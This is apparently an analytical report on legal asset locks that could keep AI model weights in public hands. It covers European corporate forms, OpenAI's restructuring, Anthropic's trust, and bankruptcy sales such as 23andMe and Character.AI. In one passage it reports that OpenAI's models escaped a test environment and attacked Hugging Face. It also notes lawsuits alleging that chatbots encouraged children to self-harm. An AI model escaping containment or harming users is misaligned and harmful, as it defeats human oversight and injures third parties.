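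Under British rules, investors in a CIC can receive some profit but have no claim on the company's growth in value. The government raised the cap on performance-related interest to its present 20% in 2014, presumably because the previous limit put lenders off. Locks can also attract money. *Community Interest Companies Guidance* says that funders tend to prefer CICs limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders to pay. But grants are unlikely to cover the cost of training a leading AI model.

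Denmark's approach is probably the most promising for a company that needs large amounts of capital. Novo Nordisk's foundation keeps control while the company sells ordinary shares on the stock market, so outside investors share fully in the profits.

### The regimes compared

None of these regimes automatically requires an organisation to keep its technology or transfer it in kind. Founders can add such a rule in some cases. The table shows how durable the basic lock would be.

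| Regime | What it locks | Who receives the remainder | Who polices it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British CIC | The value of all assets; capped dividends allowed | An asset-locked body named in the articles or chosen by the Regulator | CIC Regulator | No, except by moving to another locked form |
| British community benefit society, statutory lock | The value left after members recover their capital | A charity, CIC, similarly locked society or equivalent | FCA | No |
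| British community benefit society, voluntary lock | Profits and assets, as its rules provide | Whoever its rules name, other than members | FCA | Yes, by amending the rules with FCA approval |
| German tax-privileged organisation | All funds, above members' original contributions | A specified tax-privileged or public-law body, or a specified purpose | Tax office | Yes, at the risk of up to ten years' back taxes |
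| Proposed German company with bound assets | All profits and assets, above members' contributions | Another such company or the state | Co-operative auditing associations | No, under the ministries' plan |
| Italian co-operative of the strictest type | Indivisible reserves and, on closure, everything above members' capital and dividends | A mutual fund for co-operatives | Government and co-operative federations | Yes, by giving up its status and paying over the locked value |
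| Danish industrial foundation | The founder's gift, usually controlling shares | Whoever the charter names, sometimes including the founder's family | Danish Business Authority | Only with official permission |

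## What locks do AI developers have, and what became of OpenAI's?

OpenAI started with an ordinary American charitable asset lock. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit without shareholders. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the California attorney general, includes its certificate of incorporation. Article Five makes OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and bars any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, officer or other private person.

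Under Article Five, if OpenAI dissolves, any assets left after it has paid its debts must go either to a nonprofit that has 501(c)(3) status and operates exclusively for charitable, educational or religious purposes, or to a federal, state or local government in the US, which must use them for a public purpose.

This list is narrow for an organisation whose registration form gave its goal as benefiting "humanity as a whole". It leaves out foreign governments, United Nations agencies and any foreign charity without American tax-exempt status. It is even narrower than the federal tax rules, which accept any exempt purpose, including science and testing for public safety. A church would qualify easily, but a laboratory that tests AI systems for dangers would have to show that its work was also charitable or educational, which it probably could. The wording closely follows California's standard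 form for charities, so the founders probably did not choose the list with AI in mind.

Article Five does not name a particular charity, so it cannot fail because that charity has closed. But it lets the directors choose the recipient. Under the original bylaws, the nonprofit had between one and seven directors, who were also its only members. The same few people could therefore vote to sell the technology, dissolve the nonprofit and pick the recipient. Article Five also locked only the value of the assets, so the directors could have handed over the money from the sale instead of the technology.

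The statement of purpose in Article Three came closer to protecting the technology. It said OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open sourcing a model means publishing it for anyone to use, which makes it of little use to a private buyer who wants to control it. But in a restated certificate in 2020, OpenAI promised only to seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit. A company that sells access to a model through an app is distributing it, even if nobody outside the company sees the weights. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity, including through its "safe development and distribution".

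The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still needs some dissolution clause in its certificate, because Delaware law does not supply one that satisfies the IRS. The board could presumably widen the list of recipients to include any that the tax rules allow.

### How the technology left the nonprofit

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and moved its staff and technology into it. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary's management. Article Five still covered everything the nonprofit owned, but the nonprofit now owned an interest in the subsidiary instead of the models. A Danish foundation that holds a brewer's shares has the same gap in its lock, which covers the shares but not the brewer's own assets.

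OpenAI partly filled the gap by capping its investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit therefore took the remainder that investors usually take, while the investors' claim had a fixed maximum, rather like a lender's.

OpenAI also promised to reserve AGI for the nonprofit "to govern". Its largest backer, Microsoft, had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, but not to AGI. This exclusion was the closest OpenAI came to a lock on the asset itself, because it would have kept the most powerful systems from an investor at any price. Its weakness was that someone had to decide that a system counted as AGI, and everything short of that remained available to Microsoft.

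### What the foundation received in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to fund health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and OpenAI then agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the new company. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Other shareholders' profits are no longer capped.

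The foundation's stake has since grown in value. A tax filing put it at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. By November the company was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). This has probably raised the value of the foundation's stake further, although each sale of new shares reduces its percentage unless it buys some of them.

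Whether the foundation got a good price depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose investors under the old structure could have received at most $1,000 billion in total. The table leaves out the nonprofit's small direct stake under the old structure and the warrant under the new one.

| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
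|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1,000 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1,351 billion | $351 billion | $351 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $4,000 billion | $1,300 billion |

With these numbers, the foundation does better under the new arrangement until payouts reach about $1,351 billion, and worse after that. The real threshold could be very different, since OpenAI has not published the details of its last caps. But the caps were worth most if AI transformed the economy and made OpenAI enormously rich, the outcome they were designed for. The warrant restores some of that value to the foundation, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers.

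### The terms agreed with California and Delaware

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the conditions on which the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. The conditions depend on Class N shares, which only the foundation holds. While the foundation keeps these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

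The company also needs the foundation's written approval for certain decisions, including changing the mission and issuing new shares that carry a vote on directors. For an asset lock, the most important of these decisions are any sale of material assets and any "Deemed Liquidation Event". In venture capital, this term means a deal, typically a merger or a sale of nearly the whole business, that a company treats as if it were winding up, so that its investors get paid.

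This approval right lets the foundation veto a sale of the technology, but it sets no criteria for using the veto and does not stop the foundation from approving a sale at a good price.

The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The list does not include a sale of assets, so if the company sold its model weights but stayed under the same control, the foundation would have to approve the sale but this provision would not require it to notify the attorney general. California's general rule on charities that sell most of their assets may not apply either, because the seller would be the company and not the charity.

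The attorney general gets notice of a deal but cannot veto it, as under California's general rule. The attorney general can also hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the deal.

The foundation may also give up its Class N shares, which would end the approval rights. The memorandum leaves that decision to the foundation's board, which must act in support of the mission. The foundation would probably have to give notice first, since giving up the shares would change who controls the company.

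Some other terms protect the foundation's use of the technology. The company must give it reasonable access to research, models and staff without charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Delaware's Department of Justice counted this access, together with fair financial treatment, as one of its three main aims. But the access does not give the foundation ownership of the models, and the arrangements must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property. The foundation could presumably use a model for disease research but not publish the weights.

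California's decision not to object also relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. Regulators apply a lock on value through this kind of financial review. The states also negotiated over control and got much more of it than OpenAI had first offered, but neither set any conditions under which the technology would have to return to the charity.

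### Who would get the weights?

The foundation owns shares, rights to more shares and some cash. If it dissolved while the company carried on, these would go to another American charity or to an American government under a clause like Article Five. The weights would stay in the company.

The fate of the Class N shares would matter more than the money. If the foundation gave them up before closing, the recipient would hold a large minority stake in a company controlled by others. If the foundation could pass them on, the recipient might gain the power to appoint OpenAI's directors, but the memorandum does not provide for a successor. A children's hospital could in principle end up with a quarter of OpenAI and either no say over its models or, perhaps worse, the final say over them.

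If somebody buys the company and the foundation survives, the company still owns the weights, but the buyer controls them. The foundation must approve the deal and notify California, and it receives its share of the price. A sale of only the weights and code also needs the foundation's approval if they count as material assets. A licence that gave the buyer a copy while OpenAI kept its own might not count as a sale. According to Slashdot, the 2025 deal gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so any recipient would probably have to share the technology with Microsoft until then.

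In a liquidation, the company would sell its technology, and whoever bought it would get the model weights. The company would then pay its creditors and divide the remainder among its shareholders. If $1,000 billion remained and the foundation still held 26%, it would get $260 billion and the other shareholders $740 billion, assuming all shares ranked equally.

The foundation could bid for the weights itself, and would have an advantage because, as a shareholder, it would get back part of the price. If it paid $100 billion and the company had no debts, about $26 billion would come back to it. Finding the cash would be difficult, because nearly all the foundation's wealth consists of shares in the company that would be closing, and it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand.

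The best protection against a reckless buyer is probably a different term of the agreement, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model. The directors could argue that handing the weights to a careless buyer is a security issue and refuse the sale at any price. OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", so it is uncertain whether the rule reaches that far. Even a broad reading would only let the directors block a bad transfer, without obliging them to find a good recipient.

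### The critics and OpenAI's defence

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. The group mainly regretted that the nonprofit no longer has a right to govern AGI beyond its general powers over directors and safety, and that Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. It considers this a reversal of ends and means, since OpenAI had created the business only to pay for AGI that a nonprofit would govern.

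The campaigners also object to the financial terms, arguing that the public has lost money OpenAI had promised it unless the 26% stake and the warrant together match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up. They also worry that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution, because the foundation would collect a large bonus if the share price rose tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so such a rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

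OpenAI replies that the equity and the warrant together make the foundation likely to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success. In 2024 it argued that investors would provide the money it needed only in return for conventional shares. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, defended the result, saying it kept OpenAI among the world's largest nonprofits and gave priority to safety. The critics concede one advantage, that the foundation can start spending its wealth now, whereas profits above the caps might have taken decades to arrive or never come.

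OpenAI has a fairly good defence against the complaint about value. Unless OpenAI succeeds on an extraordinary scale, a quarter of a very valuable company is worth more to a charity than a claim on profits that may never exist. But this defence does not address the complaint about AGI, because no sum of money gives the nonprofit back its right to decide who uses the technology. Elon Musk, a founding director, sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, and some campaigners wanted its assets to go to other charities.

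Another problem with the veto is that nearly the same people would negotiate a sale for the company and then decide whether to approve it for the foundation. At the restructuring, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. California required a second foundation-only director within a year, but OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

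The evidence on how the foundation uses its powers is mixed. Kolter testified in Musk's case that the safety committee had twice formally asked for delays to models, and that nobody had resisted. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The campaigners raised this after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization". An organisation that sees itself that way may be slow to veto a sale that would multiply the grants it can make.

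No one outside OpenAI has seen the veto tested. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter and no event that would have required notice to the attorneys general. OpenAI was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and the campaigners want it to confirm that the Class N powers will survive the listing.

They also want an answer about OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not said whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones, possibly including the foundation's. If the foundation supplied the shares, a charity would bear the whole cost and private shareholders would give up nothing.

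### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware PBC and was never a nonprofit. A separate trust chooses most of its directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, states the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust gained this power in stages, as *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, however many shares Anthropic issues.

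Neither share has economic rights, so neither would receive anything in a liquidation. The money would go to holders of Class A shares, which the public can buy, and Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic's Class N shares, which are unrelated to OpenAI's, carry the same economic rights as Class A but normally no vote.

One block of these shares has a public purpose. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, or roughly 5% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If Anthropic closed with $100 billion left after its debts, the fund would receive about $5 billion at that percentage, other shareholders about $95 billion, and the trust nothing. Charities could receive more because the co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of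 their Anthropic equity, but that pledge covers their own property and does not lock the company's assets.

The trust's lack of a financial claim is deliberate. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements should insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. One advantage over OpenAI's foundation is that the trust would gain nothing from approving a lucrative sale. The disadvantage is that it has no claim on the weights or the money they raise.

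One of Anthropic's rules concerns the technology directly. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, before the stock market listing, the company's certificate required it to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through the directors it had elected. OpenAI's agreement with California has no equivalent rule specifically for models. Anthropic's rule only requires notice, and it does not specify where a model should go if the company closes.

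The trust's durability is hard to judge. In October 2026, loops pointed out that the trust agreement was not public, and presumed that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If Anthropic wanted to sell or give away all its technology, Delaware law would normally require approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the voting shares. The trust elects most of the board, and the founders' single share could supply that majority. Together, the trust and the founders could probably send the weights to a public body even if most outside shareholders objected, although the shareholders could sue. The same two groups could also sell the weights to the highest bidder. Anthropic has had far more outside shareholders to satisfy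 since November 2026, when it raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock market listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

### Why PBC status is not an asset lock

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that does little to protect their technology. It affects how directors make decisions but leaves the company's assets with the shareholders. Unlike a British community interest company (CIC), a PBC can pay unlimited dividends, and it can sell its technology and divide the proceeds among its shareholders.

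A Delaware PBC can also easily become a conventional company. Since 2020 this has required only an ordinary majority of shareholders, unless the PBC's certificate sets a higher threshold.

A PBC without an added safeguard depends entirely on its shareholders' continued support. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added one. OpenAI's company cannot change its mission without the foundation's approval and notice to the attorneys general, and Anthropic has its trust.

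xAI, the AI company that Musk founded, shows how little that can amount to. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped the status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change attracted no attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025. xAI did not have to pay anything to a charity or find a public recipient for its models, as an Italian co-operative or a CIC would have had to do in some form. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. The models thus passed to a company with ordinary shareholders, and no public body had a claim on them at any stage.

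xAI's public benefit status might have made no difference to the sale even if the company had kept it. Its directors would have had to consider the public benefit, but they could have decided that joining a richer company served it.

### DeepMind's attempt and a nonprofit alternative

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to put a lock on the company after selling it to Google in 2014. They spent years negotiating for more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had sought the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, and had told staff in 2017 that DeepMind would become a "global interest company". Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting that structure.

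The founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company and paid for its research, and any lock would have reduced the value of what Google had bought. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not take the models. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a stronger position in 2025 because it still controlled the business and two attorneys general could object to the deal. A developer that wants a lock should therefore probably adopt it before taking much outside money, even though it will then know less about what the lock will cover.

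A developer can also remain a charity and keep its technology within the charity. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, trains language models called OLMo. As a 501(c)(3) organisation, it has to commit, as OpenAI did in 2015, that any assets left at dissolution will go to exempt purposes or a government. It has no outside shareholders who would profit from a sale, but it also cannot sell shares to pay for computing, and its models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

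Ai2 publishes the weights of its OLMo models along with the training data and code. If it closed, the public would not need a dissolution clause to get those models, because anyone could already have a copy. A private buyer could acquire Ai2's name and unpublished work but could not withdraw what Ai2 had released. Publishing works well for models that are safe to release. If a model were too dangerous to release, the charity would have to keep the weights secret, and its dissolution clause would let it sell them.

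## What happens to locked technology when its holder cannot pay its debts?

A developer that runs out of money usually has no residual assets for its dissolution clause to pass on. A court oversees the sale of the technology, mainly for the creditors' benefit, and a private buyer can own it within a few months.

In the United States, a developer that cannot pay its debts can file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells everything instead. Either way, nearly everything the debtor owns goes into a pool called the estate. Section 363 of the Code allows estate assets to be sold with the court's approval, generally free of earlier claims.

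### The special rules for nonprofits

Before 2005, courts disagreed about whether a bankrupt nonprofit had to follow state charity law when it sold its assets, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Sales of Not for Profit Assets*. The hospital group Allegheny, which owed more than $1.3 billion, sold its assets over the objections of Pennsylvania's attorney general, as *Health Care Hazards and Eleemosynary Elocutions* (2005) recounts. In April 2005 Congress required bankrupt nonprofits to follow state law in such sales.

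Section 363(d)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code now allows a bankrupt nonprofit to sell property only if the sale complies with the nonbankruptcy law on transfers by nonprofits. The protection is therefore only as strong as the applicable state law. A court would review an AI charity's sale much more closely under New York's rules than under Delaware's.

Under section 541(f), a bankrupt charity with 501(c)(3) status can transfer property to a buyer without that status, but only under the conditions that would have applied if the charity had not filed for bankruptcy. It can therefore sell its model weights to a commercial laboratory if state law would have allowed the sale outside bankruptcy.

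Section 1129(a)(16) extends the rule to reorganisation plans, which set out how a Chapter 11 debtor will pay its creditors and what will happen to its business. A court can confirm a nonprofit's plan only if every transfer in it follows state law on transfers by nonprofits.

The 2005 Act also gives state attorneys general a right to be heard when a nonprofit sells its assets in bankruptcy. The right extends to the attorney general of the state where the nonprofit was formed and of any state where it does business, so California's attorney general could be heard in the bankruptcy of a Delaware charity based in San Francisco. The right does not allow attorneys general to veto the sale, and the bankruptcy court need not refer the sale to a state court.

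Section 303(a) of the Code bars creditors from forcing a nonprofit into bankruptcy. The board can therefore choose when to file, which may give it time to look for a suitable recipient. But creditors can still sue the nonprofit for what it owes, and a lender with security over the model weights can try to seize them.

*Health Care Hazards and Eleemosynary Elocutions* predicted that the 2005 changes would reduce the number of buyers for nonprofit health businesses and so lower their sale prices. Lenders would probably expect the same for an AI charity and charge it more for a loan.

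### Why a for-profit subsidiary falls outside them

None of these rules protects the technology of a for-profit company, even one that a charity controls. Sections 363(d)(1), 1129(a)(16) and 303(a) exclude business corporations, and section 541(f) covers only property that a 501(c)(3) debtor holds. The rules would therefore cover the OpenAI Foundation's shares in OpenAI's operating company if the foundation went bankrupt, but not the operating company's models if that company went bankrupt.

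Some other restrictions on selling assets still apply in bankruptcy. In *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (2025), a ruling on the sale of a genetic-testing company, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that the Bankruptcy Code does not generally exempt for-profit debtors from state limits on transfers, but does not expressly require them to comply either. Judge Brian Walsh concluded from earlier cases that they must normally comply. He pointed out that a bankrupt company cannot ignore the laws on selling firearms, bald eagles or human organs. A statute barring the sale of dangerous AI models to unlicensed buyers would presumably bind a bankrupt developer too.

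Private restrictions can also survive bankruptcy. In a 1987 case that Walsh relied on, a trustee wanted to sell certificates that a farm co-operative had issued to its members. The co-operative's bylaws required its board's consent, and an appeals court held that this requirement still applied in bankruptcy. OpenAI's foundation could cite this case to defend its veto over sales of the company's material assets. Its position would probably be weaker, because the co-operative had created the certificates with the restriction attached, while OpenAI's company owns its models and has given the foundation a veto as a shareholder.

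A reorganisation plan might get around such a restriction. Section 1123(a) requires a plan to include adequate means of carrying it out "notwithstanding any otherwise applicable nonbankruptcy law". Another appeals court relied on those words in 1988 to make a co-operative hand over similar certificates, and the appeals court that covers Delaware has since read the section similarly. A nonprofit's plan would still have to satisfy section 1129(a)(16), which does not apply to a for-profit developer's plan.

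### How courts have weighed a mission against creditors

In 2016, two bidders wanted to buy a retirement community that also provided care from Hebrew Hospital Senior Housing, an insolvent New York nonprofit. Bethel Methodist Home would keep the care on site and refund up to 100% of residents' entrance fees, but only as it sold apartments and met financial targets. The other bidder, Focus, offered less care on site but more certain refunds, with an immediate 65% for one type of contract and 100% for the others. A resident owed a $300,000 refund under the first type of contract would have received $195,000 at once from Focus, or possibly the full $300,000 later from Bethel.

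The attorney general argued that the mission could outweigh price, while the creditors' committee wanted the judge to examine any loss to creditors. According to Midpage's summary of the case, *In re HHH Choices Health Plan*, the court held that it had to balance the mission against creditors' recoveries and that neither automatically prevailed. It gave the board's choice of Bethel only limited weight because the board had not fully worked out what each bid meant for creditors. It still favoured Bethel, partly because residents would suffer if they lost on-site care.

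This is the most encouraging precedent for a public-interest bidder, since it shows that a charity's creditors are not automatically entitled to the bid they prefer. It does not establish how much less money a court would accept to protect a mission. Bethel might eventually have paid some residents more than Focus would have, and the judge found too little evidence to compare the refunds mathematically. Many of the creditors were also elderly residents the charity served. An AI charity would more likely owe money to cloud providers and banks, which would gain nothing from its mission.

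In a 2017 bankruptcy case in Los Angeles, the nonprofit owner of the 137-bed Gardens Regional hospital agreed to sell it for about $21 million. California's attorney general would approve the sale only if the for-profit buyer provided $2.24 million of charity care a year, among other conditions, and the buyer withdrew. The hospital ran short of money, discharged its patients and closed. The owner then found a buyer for most of the hospital's assets at a price effectively $8 million lower.

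The attorney general again demanded care for the poor. But state law required the attorney general's consent only for the sale of a "health facility", defined as one operated to treat patients. Judge Ernest Robles ruled that a closed hospital did not qualify. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Sale of a Nonoperating Hospital Doesn't Require State Approval*, he rejected the argument that the ruling would lead owners to shut hospitals temporarily to escape review.

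The creditors lost money, and the attorney general obtained no charity care. Legislators who wanted to copy California's hospital rule for AI would need to define the protected asset as the model weights. If the rule covered only developers operating an AI service, a bankrupt developer could switch off its servers and sell the weights without consent.

### Clauses that bankruptcy itself triggers

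Founders might try to avoid a sale with a clause that transfers the company's technology to the state if the company becomes insolvent. In the United States, such a clause would almost certainly fail. Lawyers call it an ipso facto clause, because the insolvency alone triggers it. If these clauses worked, any company could arrange for its best assets to go to somebody else on the day it failed, and its creditors could lose everything.

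Several sections of the US Bankruptcy Code override terms that would take technology away from a company because it is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. Despite such a term, section 541(c) brings the technology into the bankruptcy estate when the company files, and section 363(l) lets the company or its trustee sell it. Section 365(e) applies a similar rule to contracts under which both sides still have duties, such as many licences, so the other party generally cannot end the contract merely because the company has gone bankrupt.

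Section 365(e) has an exception for contracts that other laws bar from being transferred without consent, including many non-exclusive licences of patents and copyrights. A government that owned a model and licensed it to a developer would therefore have a better chance of ending the licence than a government would have of enforcing a developer's promise to hand over its own model.

A 501(c)(3) charity might try to defend its clause under section 541(f), which preserves the conditions that would apply without a bankruptcy case. A clause triggered by the filing itself would not be such a condition, but one triggered by an earlier date or event would have a better chance.

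Handing over the technology shortly before bankruptcy is also risky, because Section 548 lets a trustee reverse a transfer made in the previous two years if the company was insolvent and did not receive reasonably equivalent value.

British law is stricter in letting creditors ask a court to wind up a charitable company, but somewhat more flexible on insolvency clauses. Judges strike down terms meant to remove assets from creditors' reach under the anti-deprivation rule. In *Belmont Park v BNY* (2011), however, the UK Supreme Court upheld a clause in a complex financial deal because the parties had agreed it in good faith for commercial reasons. A government that had paid for part of a model might be able to use the same reasoning to defend its right to take the model back. A bare promise to give the model to the state on insolvency would probably fail in Britain too.

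### What a bankrupt AI company has to sell

A developer that trained its own model can normally sell the weights as part of its estate, but the weights' legal protection is less certain. The law firm Baker Donelson notes that weights usually count as trade secrets only if the company took reasonable steps to keep them secret, and companies in trouble have often cut their security staff and budgets.

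Licences cause more difficulty. Courts in some parts of the United States, including Delaware and California, use what lawyers call the hypothetical test, Morgan Lewis explains. Under this test, a bankrupt company that could not transfer a licence without the owner's consent cannot keep it for its own use either. A developer that built its product on another firm's model could therefore lose the right to run that model, even if it had no plans to sell the licence.

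Under section 365(n), customers who license a bankrupt developer's technology can usually keep using it if they continue to pay royalties, and a sale to a new owner does not generally end that right. A public body that bought the weights might therefore have to share them with the developer's existing commercial partners.

Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to AI. Builder.ai, an AI-assisted app development start-up, entered bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025. The case mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its AI, so it did little to settle who owns model weights or how a bankrupt company can transfer them. Two companies with large amounts of personal data offer better evidence about who ends up with such assets.

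### 23andMe

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had about 13 million customers at the time of the sale hearing, and its largest creditors were people affected by a 2023 data breach. Seven bidders took part in its auction, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the company's assets.

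TTAM then raised its offer to $305 million. The court reopened the bidding, Regeneron declined to go higher, and the nonprofit won. Wojcicki and her affiliates provided all of TTAM's funding. She also ran it and held one of its three board seats.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia at first objected to the sale of 23andMe, mostly on privacy grounds, but only five still actively opposed it at the end. An ombudsman appointed by the court to represent customers' privacy interests recommended asking each customer for consent before the transfer. Judge Walsh approved the sale without requiring that. He called selling genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (2025). *The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025), on the bankruptcy-law blog Credit Slips, agreed that he had applied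 the law correctly but suggested that the ombudsman's restrictions might have served the public.

TTAM agreed to several conditions:

- It would keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data.
- It would follow privacy laws even where nonprofits are exempt.
- It would not share personal information with insurance companies.
- It would accept limits on future mergers, bankruptcy transactions and asset sales.

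The last condition is especially useful for a lock, since it restricts what the new owner can do with the data. TTAM needs it because the data went to a subsidiary the nonprofit owns. If that subsidiary counted as a business corporation and later went bankrupt, the special rules for nonprofits would not protect the data.

California appealed and asked for the sale of 23andMe to be delayed, but a federal appeals court refused the delay. The sale closed in July 2025 with the state's challenge still undecided, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, an account by 23andMe's lawyers. An attorney general who wants to protect an AI model needs to persuade the court before the sale, because a buyer could copy or change the weights during an appeal.

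The states also had a financial interest in the bankruptcy. 23andMe's estate agreed in July 2026 to pay participating states $18 million over the data breach, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont AG joins multistate genetic data breach settlement in 23andMe bankruptcy* (2026). A state with a claim against a failed AI developer could likewise want the model to go to a safe buyer and sell for a high price, even if no bidder offered both.

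### Character.AI

Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves. Disney made the opening bid for a licence to some of its technology.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for the rest, offering to pay $10 million and take on some debts. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the company's founders had registered it one day before Character.AI selected it, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret. Smirks and Pangs would receive a $350,000 fee if another bidder won.

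Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They argued that the buyer could use or resell private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and any models trained on it (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The states cited orders from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requiring companies to destroy models built with improperly collected data. If a court ordered the same for an AI developer's main model, nobody could lawfully receive it, however carefully the founders had written their lock.

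The signed contract gave the judge little room to add safeguards. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent and imposing no duties on the buyer beyond those it had accepted. A judge who insisted on more could lose the buyer, as California's attorney general lost the buyer for the hospital.

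Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The investment fund Octave Fund I backs Smirks and Pangs, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The purchase includes the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for $20 million. In its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that no accounts or data of users under 18 will go to the buyer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, so the judge could still change the terms or refuse approval.

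### Could a public or nonprofit bidder win?

TTAM's victory shows that a nonprofit can win a bankruptcy auction, but TTAM had to offer $49 million more than a drug company. It had a wealthy founder who knew the business and wanted it back. Most charities have no such backer. None of the bidders that Character.AI named when it announced the results appears to be a nonprofit or public body.

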